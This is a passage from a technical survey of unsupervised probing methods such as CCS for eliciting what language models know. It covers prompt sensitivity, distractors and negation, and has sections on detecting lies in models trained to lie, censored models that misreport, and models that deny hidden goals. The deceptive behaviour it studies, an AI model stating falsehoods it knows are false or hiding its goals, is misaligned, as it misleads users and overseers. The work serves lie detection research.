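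### Can a probe beat the output without finding hidden knowledge?

Outside such experiments, researchers often infer hidden knowledge from the fact that a probe is more accurate than the model's output. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, argue that this inference is usually wrong, because an average can hide several kinds of disagreement:

| Kind of disagreement | What happens |
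|---|---|
| Confabulation | The output is confident and wrong, and the probe is uncertain |
| Heterogeneity | The output does better on some questions and the probe on others |
| "Deception" | The output is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right |

They put "deception" in quotation marks because they don't claim that a model intends anything. Only this last kind looks like knowledge that the model has but doesn't state.

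Confabulation can make a probe more accurate than the model's output, as an example with invented numbers shows. A model answers 100 questions, of which it knows 60 and has only weak evidence about the other 40. Its output is biased towards "yes", so it confidently answers "yes" to all 40 and gets 20 right. A probe that reads the weak evidence gets 24 of the 40 right, with about 60% confidence in each answer. The probe's accuracy is 84% and the output's is 80%, even though the model never stated the opposite of an answer it clearly knew.

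To see which kinds occur in practice, Liu and colleagues compared outputs with supervised linear probes for two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used three datasets: search queries with yes-no answers (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true or false claims about everyday knowledge (CREAK). The accuracies for GPT-J were:

| Dataset | Output | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
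| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe and the model's output rarely contradicted each other confidently on BoolQ and SciQ. In most disagreements, at least one of the two was uncertain. The output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, which we wouldn't expect if the probe read the same knowledge as the output and only avoided the output's false statements. On SciQ, combining the two worked better than using either alone, so each contained information that the other lacked.

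CREAK was the only dataset with a significant number of "deception" cases, but the probe also made many mistakes on it. It was also the dataset where the output did no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format per experiment and think a better one probably exists, especially for CREAK. So the cases that look most like hidden knowledge may come from a prompt that didn't suit the models.

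Some of the probes' lead also comes from their training labels. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. In a talk with the same title, Casper (2023) mentions unpublished experiments in which they trained the probe for contrast consistency, as CCS does, and the fine-tuned model again did better. That comparison is less informative because only the fine-tuned model was trained on correct labels.

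These results show that CCS's average lead of 4 points over calibrated zero-shot answers could come entirely from questions on which the models were unsure. They don't rule out hidden knowledge in other models, since these two are tiny by 2026 standards and nobody had trained them to mislead. A test for hidden knowledge has to examine each confident contradiction between the probe and the output, and count how often each was right.

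### Does the model know that its answer is false?

Burns and colleagues didn't test CCS on models that lie because they knew of no suitable setup in 2022. They suggested lie detection as a good stress test once such a setup existed. Researchers have since built many models that lie, but the test works only if the model knows the truth while it states the falsehood.

It is hard to establish whether a model knows its own answer is wrong, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever a trigger, such as Bob's name, appears in the prompt may still represent those answers as false. But it may also have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, or it may produce the wrong answer as a reflex that has little to do with what it believes.

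Prompts that ask a model to lie have a different problem, which is that the model may write a lie for a character without trying to deceive anyone. *The MASK Benchmark* tells models to play parts such as a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it wrote a scene with stage directions, as if the task were to write fiction.

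A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity, although telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked in the MASK scenarios. They conclude that the instruction probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, a probe that classified "I am Qwen" as true would have detected the model's belief correctly, and it would be a mistake to score that result as an error.

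Whether a model believes its wrong answers matters more for detecting lies than for eliciting knowledge. Elicitation only needs the correct answer to be in the activations, so the quirky models count as knowing the answers to questions Bob gets wrong, whatever they believe while playing Bob. But an unsupervised method has to find those answers without labels, and it may well find the model's current belief instead. So a failure on a model that was meant to be lying isn't strong evidence against the method until someone has checked what the model believes.

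Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- The conversation itself contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool the model has just used.
- The model asserts the statement once researchers remove whatever was putting pressure on it to deny it.
- The model could only have done as well as it did in training by learning the statement.

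*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses evidence of the second kind. It gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same claim three times without that reason and checks that the replies agree. This separates lies from honest mistakes, but it can't confirm knowledge that never appears in any output, which is the knowledge unsupervised elicitation would be most useful for.

Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?* (2026), found that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they claim, which makes both good and bad results on them hard to interpret. They surveyed seven families of such models. Most of the builders had checked that their models behaved as intended, but not that a consistent belief lay behind the behaviour. To replace these models, they trained 13 that reason in writing before they answer, and used the written reasoning to verify what each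 one believes.

*Rift* (2026) proposes a control that would help here. It trains an honest model, a model that lies despite knowing the truth, and a "naive liar" that learns to give the same wrong answers without ever being trained on the right ones. A signal that appears in the knowing liar but not in the naive one can't just be a sign of wrong answers. But if the questions are about ordinary facts, the naive liar may have learned the truth from its original training text, and fine-tuning it on wrong answers needn't erase that knowledge. The control should therefore work better with invented facts.

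### How do label-free methods do on models that lie?

Mallen and colleagues' experiments remain the clearest test of CCS and the PCA probe on models that have learned to answer wrongly. More recent work on lying models got some of its best results from simpler methods of eliciting the truth without labels for the questions at issue.

One method is to ask the model whether it just lied. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to avoid or misreport politically sensitive subjects. Their false answers are a more natural test than Bob's, since nobody built these models for an experiment on lie detection. Asking the same model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline, so a model that denies something in one reply can evidently contradict the denial in the next. Probes were an effective alternative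 that took little compute.

Another approach is to ask for honesty in the prompt. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of methods on models that state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception were among the best. Anthropic has also reported cases in which specially trained lie detectors barely beat a model prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better.

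These results raise the standard for unsupervised elicitation, because beating a model's first, false answer isn't enough if a follow-up question gets the true one. But follow-up questions work only if the model cooperates, and a model that lies consistently would also deny having lied. A useful comparison between probing and asking would therefore use models that keep giving the false answer when questioned, with independent evidence that they know the true one. A probe could have a real advantage on those models.

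### Would a probe for human belief pass?

Passing the tests so far would be evidence that a method does more than copy the model's output, but it wouldn't show whether the method tracks the model's knowledge or what an informed person would say. People know that the 1992 Olympics weren't on the moon and that 23 + 45 isn't 78, so a probe for human belief would get these questions right whatever the model said. In the quirky models, a probe for what Alice would say would also get the questions right, because Alice is always right.

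Questions about the model itself offer a way round this. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models to have different hidden goals. Both models deny having one particular goal, but only one of them is lying. Without the models' written reasoning, the two conversations look the same, so a reader could not tell which model was lying. The best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, whereas a probe that tracked what a reader would believe should score about 0.5.

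That probe is supervised. It was trained on 163,016 labelled conversations, most of which contain the evidence for whether the model's statement is true, and it generalized to goals that the conversation doesn't reveal. So the model contains the information, but the result doesn't show that an unsupervised method would find it. CCS would need questions about the model with a good mix of "yes" and "no" answers, because if every denial is false, subtracting the means removes the difference between true and false statements.

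Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false, even if it is actually true. This definition suggests an even sharper test. Researchers could train a model to believe something false that nobody else believes, then pressure it to state the truth. A method that tracks human belief would label the model's statement true, while one that tracks the model's own belief would label it false. The researchers would know both answers in advance because they chose the false belief.

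## Does changing the prompt change what the method finds?

A method that elicits a model's knowledge should give the same answer when someone only rewords the question, and a different answer when someone asks a new question about the same text that has a different correct answer. The easiest way to meet the first requirement is to ignore the question, but a method that does this fails the second.

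Suppose we have a set of political statements. Half are accurate, half are left-wing, and the two properties are unrelated. We can ask "Is this statement accurate?", reword that as "True or false?", or ask "Is this statement left-wing?" The table shows how often a method would give a statement the same verdict under two prompts, depending on what its verdicts follow:

| What the verdicts follow | Accuracy question, two wordings | Accuracy question and politics question |
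|---|---|---|
| The right answer to the question asked | 100% | 50% |
| What an informed person would answer | 100% | 50% |
| Political leaning, whatever the question | 100% | 100% |
| A coin flip | 50% | 50% |

The figures are idealized, but they show why a test that uses only rewording can be gamed, since a classifier that detects only political leaning passes it perfectly. Adding the politics question exposes that classifier, but not a probe for human belief, because people also give the same answer when a question is reworded and a different answer when they are asked a different question.

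### How much does accuracy vary between prompts?

Burns and colleagues wrote 8 to 13 prompts for each of their ten datasets. For each model and dataset, they computed the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts (roughly, how far a typical prompt is from the average), and then averaged these over the datasets:

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
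| DeBERTa | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-J | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| T5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| T0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Mean without T0 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

On average, CCS's spread is about half that of the calibrated zero-shot answers. T0 is the exception. Its direct answers were also the most accurate of any model's, so CCS's advantage may disappear when a model already performs the task well.

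Some of CCS's stability is built into the procedure. It trains on all the prompts for a dataset together, so it has already seen every wording it is tested on. It also subtracts the means separately for each prompt, which removes anything a particular wording adds to every text. The result therefore shows that CCS can handle a range of known wordings at once, but it is weaker evidence that CCS can handle new ones.

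The spread of accuracy is also a poor measure of whether verdicts stay the same. Someone who flips a coin for each of 400 questions, and flips again for every prompt, gets an accuracy with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

That is lower than CCS's 3.2, although half of the coin's verdicts change from one prompt to the next. Even at CCS's average accuracy of 71%, two prompts could give different verdicts on as many as 58% of the questions and still be equally accurate. Comparing the verdicts question by question would avoid this problem and needs no labels.

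A classifier that uses only sentiment would do even better than the coin. Two of the ten datasets consist of film and product reviews, and the question is always whether the review is positive. On these, the sentiment classifier would have high accuracy and no spread, and it would give the same answers if the question were changed to whether the reviewer had watched the film at home.

### Three ways to ask about misconceptions

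Farquhar and colleagues looked at plausible wordings of the prompt for TruthfulQA. Their default prompt gives a question and an answer, then asks whether the answer is true. The "professor" prompt begins with a paragraph about a Professor Smith, who has been told to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. TruthfulQA's creators had written this paragraph to get better answers from models. The "literal" prompt keeps the instructions but drops the professor.

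On Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was lowest with the default prompt, especially for the PCA probe and for k-means, which sorts the contrast-pair differences into two clusters. The prompt's effect was less systematic on two smaller models, and on one of them accuracy was mostly at chance with every prompt.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, ran much the same comparison on Mistral 7B, using CommonClaim, another dataset with many common misconceptions:

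| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA probe | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the activations contained about the same amount of usable information each time. But the prompt affected how easily a method without labels could find that information. The gap between the PCA probe and the supervised probe shrank from 15 points to 2. Mentioning a professor added little to the effect of the instructions.

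Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods detected knowledge, adding an instruction to take questions literally shouldn't matter. This seems too strong. Suppose the question is what happens when you break a mirror, and the proposed answer is seven years of bad luck. That answer is correct as a report of the superstition but false as a claim about the world, and the instruction settles which reading is meant. A change of verdict here would be a proper response to a different question. The constant supervised score doesn't show which explanation is right, because a supervised probe learns the intended reading from its labels regardless of the prompt. It would help to know whether the improvement comes mostly from ambiguous questions like this one.

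Either way, the paper is right that a user without labels has to pick a prompt, a choice that can make a 13-point difference, and that the method provides no way to tell which prompt is best. The CCS loss can't be used to choose, because low-loss probes exist for every possible labelling.

### Changing the end of the text

CCS normally reads the activations at the last token, which is the answer itself. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger added a suffix after the answer, reasoning that a feature for truth should still be detectable a few words later.

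Adding a suffix to the prompt made no difference on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J, adding a full stop was harmless, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate when it read the last layer. The supervised probe stayed accurate on the same activations, so CCS was missing information that was still there. CCS was much more robust when it read the layer eight before the last.

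Roger's tentative explanation is that GPT-J's last layers keep mainly the information needed to predict the next token. Immediately after an answer, that may include whether the answer was right. After "Mark for this question:", the model has to predict a mark, and other information may become more prominent. He couldn't explain why the supervised probe still did so well.

Every question had the same suffix, so the method couldn't use the suffix to divide the questions into two groups. The suffix could only make truth less prominent relative to whatever else was in the activations. The test is fairly hard to dismiss because real texts rarely end exactly at the point where they become true or false.

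### Does the information survive rewording?

When an unsupervised probe does worse on a reworded question, the cause may be the method or the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined the second possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order (in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*) and machine translation into French and Spanish. They then trained new supervised probes on the altered statements, rather than reusing probes trained on the originals. A low score therefore means that true and false statements have become harder to separate, even for a probe trained with labels on the same kind of text.

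On simple factual statements, the starting AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96. Typos and changes to punctuation and word order lowered the score roughly in line with how unlikely the altered text was under the model. Translation lowered it more than this pattern predicts, but negating the statements did not lower the non-linear probe's score. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The score fell most for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models.

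The researchers conclude that the models' knowledge itself is brittle. A more modest reading is that heavy typos would keep a model from recognizing a word, so it couldn't apply what it knows about that word. The researchers acknowledge that some of the changes are unnatural and that natural paraphrases are hard to generate automatically, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary rewording. But it shows that a stability test needs a control, such as a supervised probe trained on the same reworded text. If that probe also does worse, we can't expect the unsupervised method to do as well as before.

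Other researchers kept a supervised probe fixed and changed the text, with very mixed results:

- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 on new questions when the answers began with phrases such as "To be precise". This is a mild change, because the answer itself stayed the same.
- *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" on reworded TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC fell from almost exactly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing individual words did about as much damage as translating the question into another language and back.
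- *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used five templates for 80 questions about cause and effect. A probe trained on each template reached at least 95% accuracy on that template, but no single direction worked across all five.
- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking the model to judge correctness gave a different truth direction from giving it the bare statement. Differently worded instructions, however, led to very similar directions.

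These results suggest that at least some models may have no single truth direction that works for every prompt. This is a smaller problem for unsupervised methods than for supervised ones, because a user can retrain CCS on each new wording without labels. The direction can then change between prompts, as long as the classifications stay the same. But each retraining brings back the sign ambiguity, and the probe may pick up a feature other than truth.

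### Random words

The easiest way to study whether a probe picks up a feature other than the right answer is to add such a feature to the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues did this in three experiments and scored the probes against both the right answers and the added feature. They fitted each method 50 times with different seeds. The main results are for Chinchilla.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a proposed verdict, "positive" or "negative". The researchers randomly appended "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both prompts in a contrast pair.

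The unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. The PCA probe and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" very well. CCS's results varied with its random starting weights, and many of its probes separated the two words perfectly.

The added words can still affect the activations after the means are subtracted, as with the earlier feature "begins with 'Are'", if the model represents the combination of the word and the answer. As a toy example, suppose that one activation represents this combination. For "Banana", it is +3 on the "positive" half and −3 on the "negative" half, and for "Shed" the signs are reversed. A second activation represents truth and is +1 for the true half and −1 for the false half.

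The combination averages zero across the "positive" halves, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The difference between the halves of a pair is 6 or −6 for the combination, and 2 or −2 for truth. PCA finds the direction with the most variation, which here is the one that separates "Banana" from "Shed".

The random words didn't always have this effect. On a dataset about the topics of short texts, PCA and k-means still found the right answers, while CCS sometimes found them and sometimes found the random words instead. T5-FLAN-XXL, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, was generally less affected.

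### Alice's opinions

The second experiment replaces the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees. It then gives the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and the question "What do you think?" The text ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

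All the unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's sentiment badly. CCS predicted Alice's opinion more consistently than it had predicted the random words. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5, but the researchers used five for T5-FLAN-XXL.

The probe seems to have found a simulated character's belief, but the researchers point out a simpler explanation. Alice's opinion and the proposed answer each contain the word "positive" or "negative", so a probe could predict her opinion perfectly by detecting whether the two words match, without representing what anyone believes. Rewriting her opinion as "Alice loved it" would be one way to separate the two explanations.

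The third experiment partly addresses this, because Alice never states an opinion about the text the probe has to classify. The task is to choose the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt first shows Alice answering three examples. She answers correctly unless the topic is a company, and the prompt explains that she avoids saying "Company" because she is an anti-capitalist. Half the test texts are about companies. The researchers chose each probe's sign using the other half, so a probe that predicted Alice's answers would score well on that half and badly on the company texts.

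| Experiment on Chinchilla | CCS | PCA probe and k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | Many probes follow the added word | Follow the added word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Follows Alice | Follow Alice |
| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half of the probes follow Alice on companies | Mostly give the right topic |

On the company texts, the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, fell into two groups, one that followed Alice and one that gave the actual topic. The probes did well on the other texts, so their errors on companies weren't a general failure. The effect didn't appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce it on any of the three models they tried.

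### Are these prompts fair?

The probes in both Alice experiments arguably did what the prompt required. In the implied-opinion experiment, the text that the probe classifies ends with a statement of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice always gives the wrong answer for companies, the true statement is the one that reports her giving the wrong answer, so a probe that tracks Alice's answers classifies it correctly.

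The stated-opinion prompt has a similar weakness. A reader who believes its statement that everyone agrees with Alice and always copies her answers should expect "I think it is positive" to be true exactly when Alice thinks so. Under the two demands, these verdicts count as changing because the question changed.

That defence weakens the conclusion that the probes failed to find what the model knew, but it doesn't help a user who wanted to know the sentiment or the topic. It also doesn't apply to "Banana" and "Shed", which have no bearing on whether a review is positive.

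The usual objection is that no real dataset would contain anything like the random words. Farquhar and colleagues concede this, and it is part of why they went on to test opinions. But since the two versions of a prompt differ only in the added words, we can be confident that those words caused the change. The experiment can't show how often ordinary data contain a feature that is more prominent than truth.

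The size of the effect is also uncertain. On Mistral 7B, Laurito and colleagues confirmed that adding random words to the prompts reduces CCS's accuracy to near chance. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 56%, but only a few of its probes had learned her opinion. The others tracked neither her opinion nor the right answer. On other models, her opinion often interfered with CCS, though less than in the original experiments.

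### More realistic distractions

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on distractions that are closer to real ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B without any training to follow instructions. Each item from GSM8K has a maths problem and two solutions, one right and one wrong, and the claim to judge is that Response 1 is more correct than Response 2. They then added one of three features, unrelated to which solution was right:

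| Added feature | How it appears | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user says that a professor gave the answer found in one of the solutions | Drops by over 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The small effects are encouraging because they show that many superficial differences are harmless. The researchers suggest that the professor matters most because his answer is the most salient of the three features. This is plausible, but they infer that his answer is salient from how much it harms the method. The explanation would be testable with an independent measure of salience, such as how much of the variation between the halves of contrast pairs lies along each feature's direction.

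Another explanation is that the model treats the professor's answer as evidence. A model that can't tell which of two solutions is right has good reason to trust an expert, and it can't know that this professor is right only half the time. A method that follows the professor could then be accurately reporting the model's mistaken belief. Testing only problems that the model can clearly solve by itself would rule this out. If the method still follows the professor on those problems, it has failed to report what the model thinks.

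The same paper includes two datasets with naturally occurring distractions, which test the second demand directly. LIAR contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's predictions still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were methods that combine many PCA directions.

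Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. The exception here was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which uses the model's own earlier answers as examples. So no method without labels for the task passed on both datasets, and a user without labels wouldn't know which exception to rely on.

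Someone who had tested the methods only on political leaning would have wrongly concluded that they worked. Both the prompting methods and the probes failed, so the problem isn't specific to reading activations. ICM failed to discover a hidden preference for poems about the sun for a similar reason, although in that case the prompt gave no hint of what the labels meant, while the LIAR prompt states the question explicitly.

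A model of this size may not know whether many of the political statements are accurate, and a method can't elicit knowledge the model lacks. The LIAR result is therefore worse for the method if a supervised probe does well on the factual question. But even if the model doesn't know, the verdicts should be close to chance and low in confidence. Verdicts that follow politics are worse, because they look like answers to the factual question.

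The results may not carry over fully to the assistants most people use. In the earlier experiments, the model trained to follow instructions was harder to distract, and such training presumably makes the question in the prompt more prominent. It's unclear how much this would help on data like LIAR.

### Removing a distraction by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy called cluster normalization. It changes how CCS and the PCA probe subtract the means:

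1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two halves. One half is true and the other is false, so truth should cancel out, while anything the halves share, such as the word "Banana", remains.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters with similar averages. Nobody has to say how many clusters there are or what they stand for.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" halves from those halves, and do the same for the "negative" ones. (The method rescales the activations within each cluster too.)
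4. Train the probe as usual.

In the toy example, all the "Banana" pairs should end up in one cluster. Their "positive" halves all have a combination value of +3, so subtracting the cluster's mean of +3 leaves zero. The truth values vary within the cluster, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove the differences between them.

The results on Mistral 7B were:

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
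|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA probe | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA probe | 68% | 69% | 85% |

For CCS, this closes about 59% of the gap to the supervised probe with random words and 72% with Alice's opinion. The PCA probe benefits just as clearly with random words but hardly at all with Alice's opinion. The researchers applied the usual normalization to the test questions, so the gains come from finding a better direction rather than from cleaning up the test data.

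With the three prompts about misconceptions, cluster normalization changed no result by more than a point. The researchers expected this because there was no added feature to remove. They state that the method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

The clustering method also brought no appreciable improvement when Canavan and colleagues tried it with CCS and PCA on a more realistic distraction, the maths problems with a professor's answer. One possible reason is that Alice's opinion takes only two values, which form natural clusters, whereas the professor gives a different number for every problem. To separate the pairs usefully, the clustering would have to group them by which response agrees with him, and other differences between the problems may be more prominent.

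The method could even remove the information the probe is looking for. Both halves of a pair contain the same review, with the same sentiment, so the clusters might separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. "Positive" would then be the right answer throughout one cluster, and subtracting the cluster's mean would erase the information about truth. Laurito and colleagues mention the underlying assumption that the average of a pair contains no information related to knowledge, and say that it seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. Accuracy on film reviews still rose, so the problem didn't ruin their results, though it could account for some of the remaining gap.

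### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two other remedies. An ensemble combines the scores of many probes, in the hope that some track the right feature. They used up to 256 random probes or PCA directions. Since each probe's sign is arbitrary, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples.

This kind of consensus works poorly when most of the probes share the same distraction. If 60% of them mainly track politics and 40% mainly track accuracy, adding their scores will tend to strengthen the political signal. The ensembles of PCA directions did give the best results on LIAR's factual question, perhaps because the directions are orthogonal, which makes it harder for the most salient one to dominate. But ensembling didn't reliably help elsewhere. Rescaling the probes to have equal influence lowered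 accuracy on the problems that included a professor.

The other remedy adds correct labels from a much easier task, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers used these labels in two ways. One was to train a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus a supervised loss for the easy ones. The other was to weight the probes in an ensemble by how well they did on the easy task:

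$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{\text{AUROC}_i - 0.5}{0.1}\right)$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times as much weight as one with 0.6. In principle, the method uses the unlabelled questions to find features that are prominent in the task, and the easy labels to identify which of those features are related to correctness.

Both combinations sometimes did better than the methods they were built from, but neither solved the problem. On Civil Comments, their predictions still matched toxicity at least as closely as the property in the prompt. The easy labels can rule out a distraction only if that distraction also varies in the easy examples. Statements such as "51 is larger than 32" involve no professors, politics or insults, so a probe that is sensitive to those features can still do well on them. Adding a professor who is right half the time to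 the number comparisons would train the probe to ignore him, but a researcher would think to do this only if they already suspected that the professor was a distraction.

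## Does it carry over from one subject to another?

A probe that judges statements about cities correctly may have learned something that holds only for cities. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a clear case of this in Llama 3 8B (*Truth is Universal*, 2024). They located the directions that separate true from false statements on six subjects and removed them from the activations used to train a supervised probe. The probe could still tell true statements about cities from false ones, but it no longer worked on other subjects.

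Transfer tests are meant to catch such probes. Researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on another without retraining. A probe that reads a general representation of truth must pass. An unsupervised method doesn't strictly need to pass, because a user can retrain it on each new subject, just as on each new prompt, provided they can determine the sign each time.

### Training on product reviews, testing on other tasks

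To check whether CCS had only learned which of two answers is more likely to be right in a particular dataset, Burns and colleagues trained it on each of their ten datasets and tested each probe on all the others. The datasets cover different tasks, such as judging reviews, identifying topics and completing stories. Some use "Positive" and "Negative" as answers, and others use "Yes" and "No".

The probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly more than the 71.2% that CCS reached when trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues guess that right and wrong answers differ especially clearly in the activations on easy tasks like this one. Several other training sets gave similar results.

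In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tested whether one probe could work for every dataset. He trained a single CCS probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well as separate probes for each. He kept only datasets that a supervised probe could solve, so the result applies to questions the model clearly can answer. He concluded that CCS finds some property the datasets share, rather than an odd heuristic for each, but that nobody knows whether this property is the model's beliefs.

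These results are less impressive for two reasons related to scoring. Random probes also do well on some of the easy datasets, so a transfer score needs a baseline from random probes on the same test dataset. Burns and colleagues also choose the better sign separately for each test set. Reversed verdicts are one of the main ways probes fail to transfer, and this rule can hide them.

### What happens when a statement contains "not"

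Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, studied supervised probes that had passed a transfer test. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains a small neural network on a model's activations, using LLaMA 30B and seven sets of labelled statements. The subjects were animals, capitals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. When they trained on six subjects and tested on the seventh, accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 97% on capitals. (The capitals overlap with the cities, and the researchers kept the best of ten probes each time, so these figures are somewhat generous.)

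They then negated the statements about facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true:

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training data | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
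| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six results without extra training data are worse than chance. The extra data included the labelled original of every negated statement in the test and labelled negations from the other subject. Even so, no probe got above 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in data that differs even slightly.

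CCS also failed in their experiments. They used a statement and its negation as each contrast pair, and the probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the reported runs. But accuracy was only 50–57%, even with the better of the two signs. In two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for statements without "not" and at most 0.04 for statements with it. The probes had learned to detect the negation, which also satisfies the CCS loss.

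Subtracting the means should have prevented this, and Levinstein and Herrmann say they did subtract them. The kind of probe may partly explain the result. After the subtraction, a linear probe's weighted sum has the same average for both groups, so it can hardly put nearly all of one group near 1 and nearly all of the other near 0. The probes in the reported runs had a hidden layer of 100 units, which could let them distinguish the groups by how their activations are spread out. Levinstein and Herrmann tried various methods and always got low accuracy, but the detection of "not" may be better evidence about flexible probes than about CCS in its usual linear form.

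### Can more consistency conditions single out truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann don't think that better normalization would solve the problem, because consistency alone can't identify truth. Take a statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed. By the rules of probability,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{, or not } P) = 1$$

So a probe could output the probability that $x$ is true and commonly believed for one half of a pair, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed for the other half. The outputs would add up to 1, as CCS requires. Checking all the other axioms of probability would rule out some properties, but far from all.

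This resembles the theorems by Farquhar and colleagues, except that it names features a model might plausibly represent. However, some of these features are less of a threat than the equation suggests. A probe applies the same rule to both halves of a pair. Suppose the rule is "true and commonly believed", and the pair consists of a little-known truth and its negation. Neither half is both true and commonly believed, so the probe outputs 0 for both, and the consistency loss is 1. Little-known truths in the training data would therefore count against this rule, but not against "most people would say so", as long as most people have an opinion.

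Levinstein and Herrmann similarly argue that researchers can label only statements they are sure about, so "true and easy to verify" or "accepted by scientists" fits the labels as well as "true" does. Unsupervised methods don't need labels for training, but any transfer test does, so the same problem applies there.

### Why negation breaks some truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that the failing probes might instead track whether a statement joins closely associated words. They studied linear probes on the LLaMA 2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". True statements of this kind also join closely associated words, and inserting "not" makes them false but leaves the association in place. The probability that the model assigns to the text follows the same pattern, with a correlation with truth of 0.85 for the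 statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

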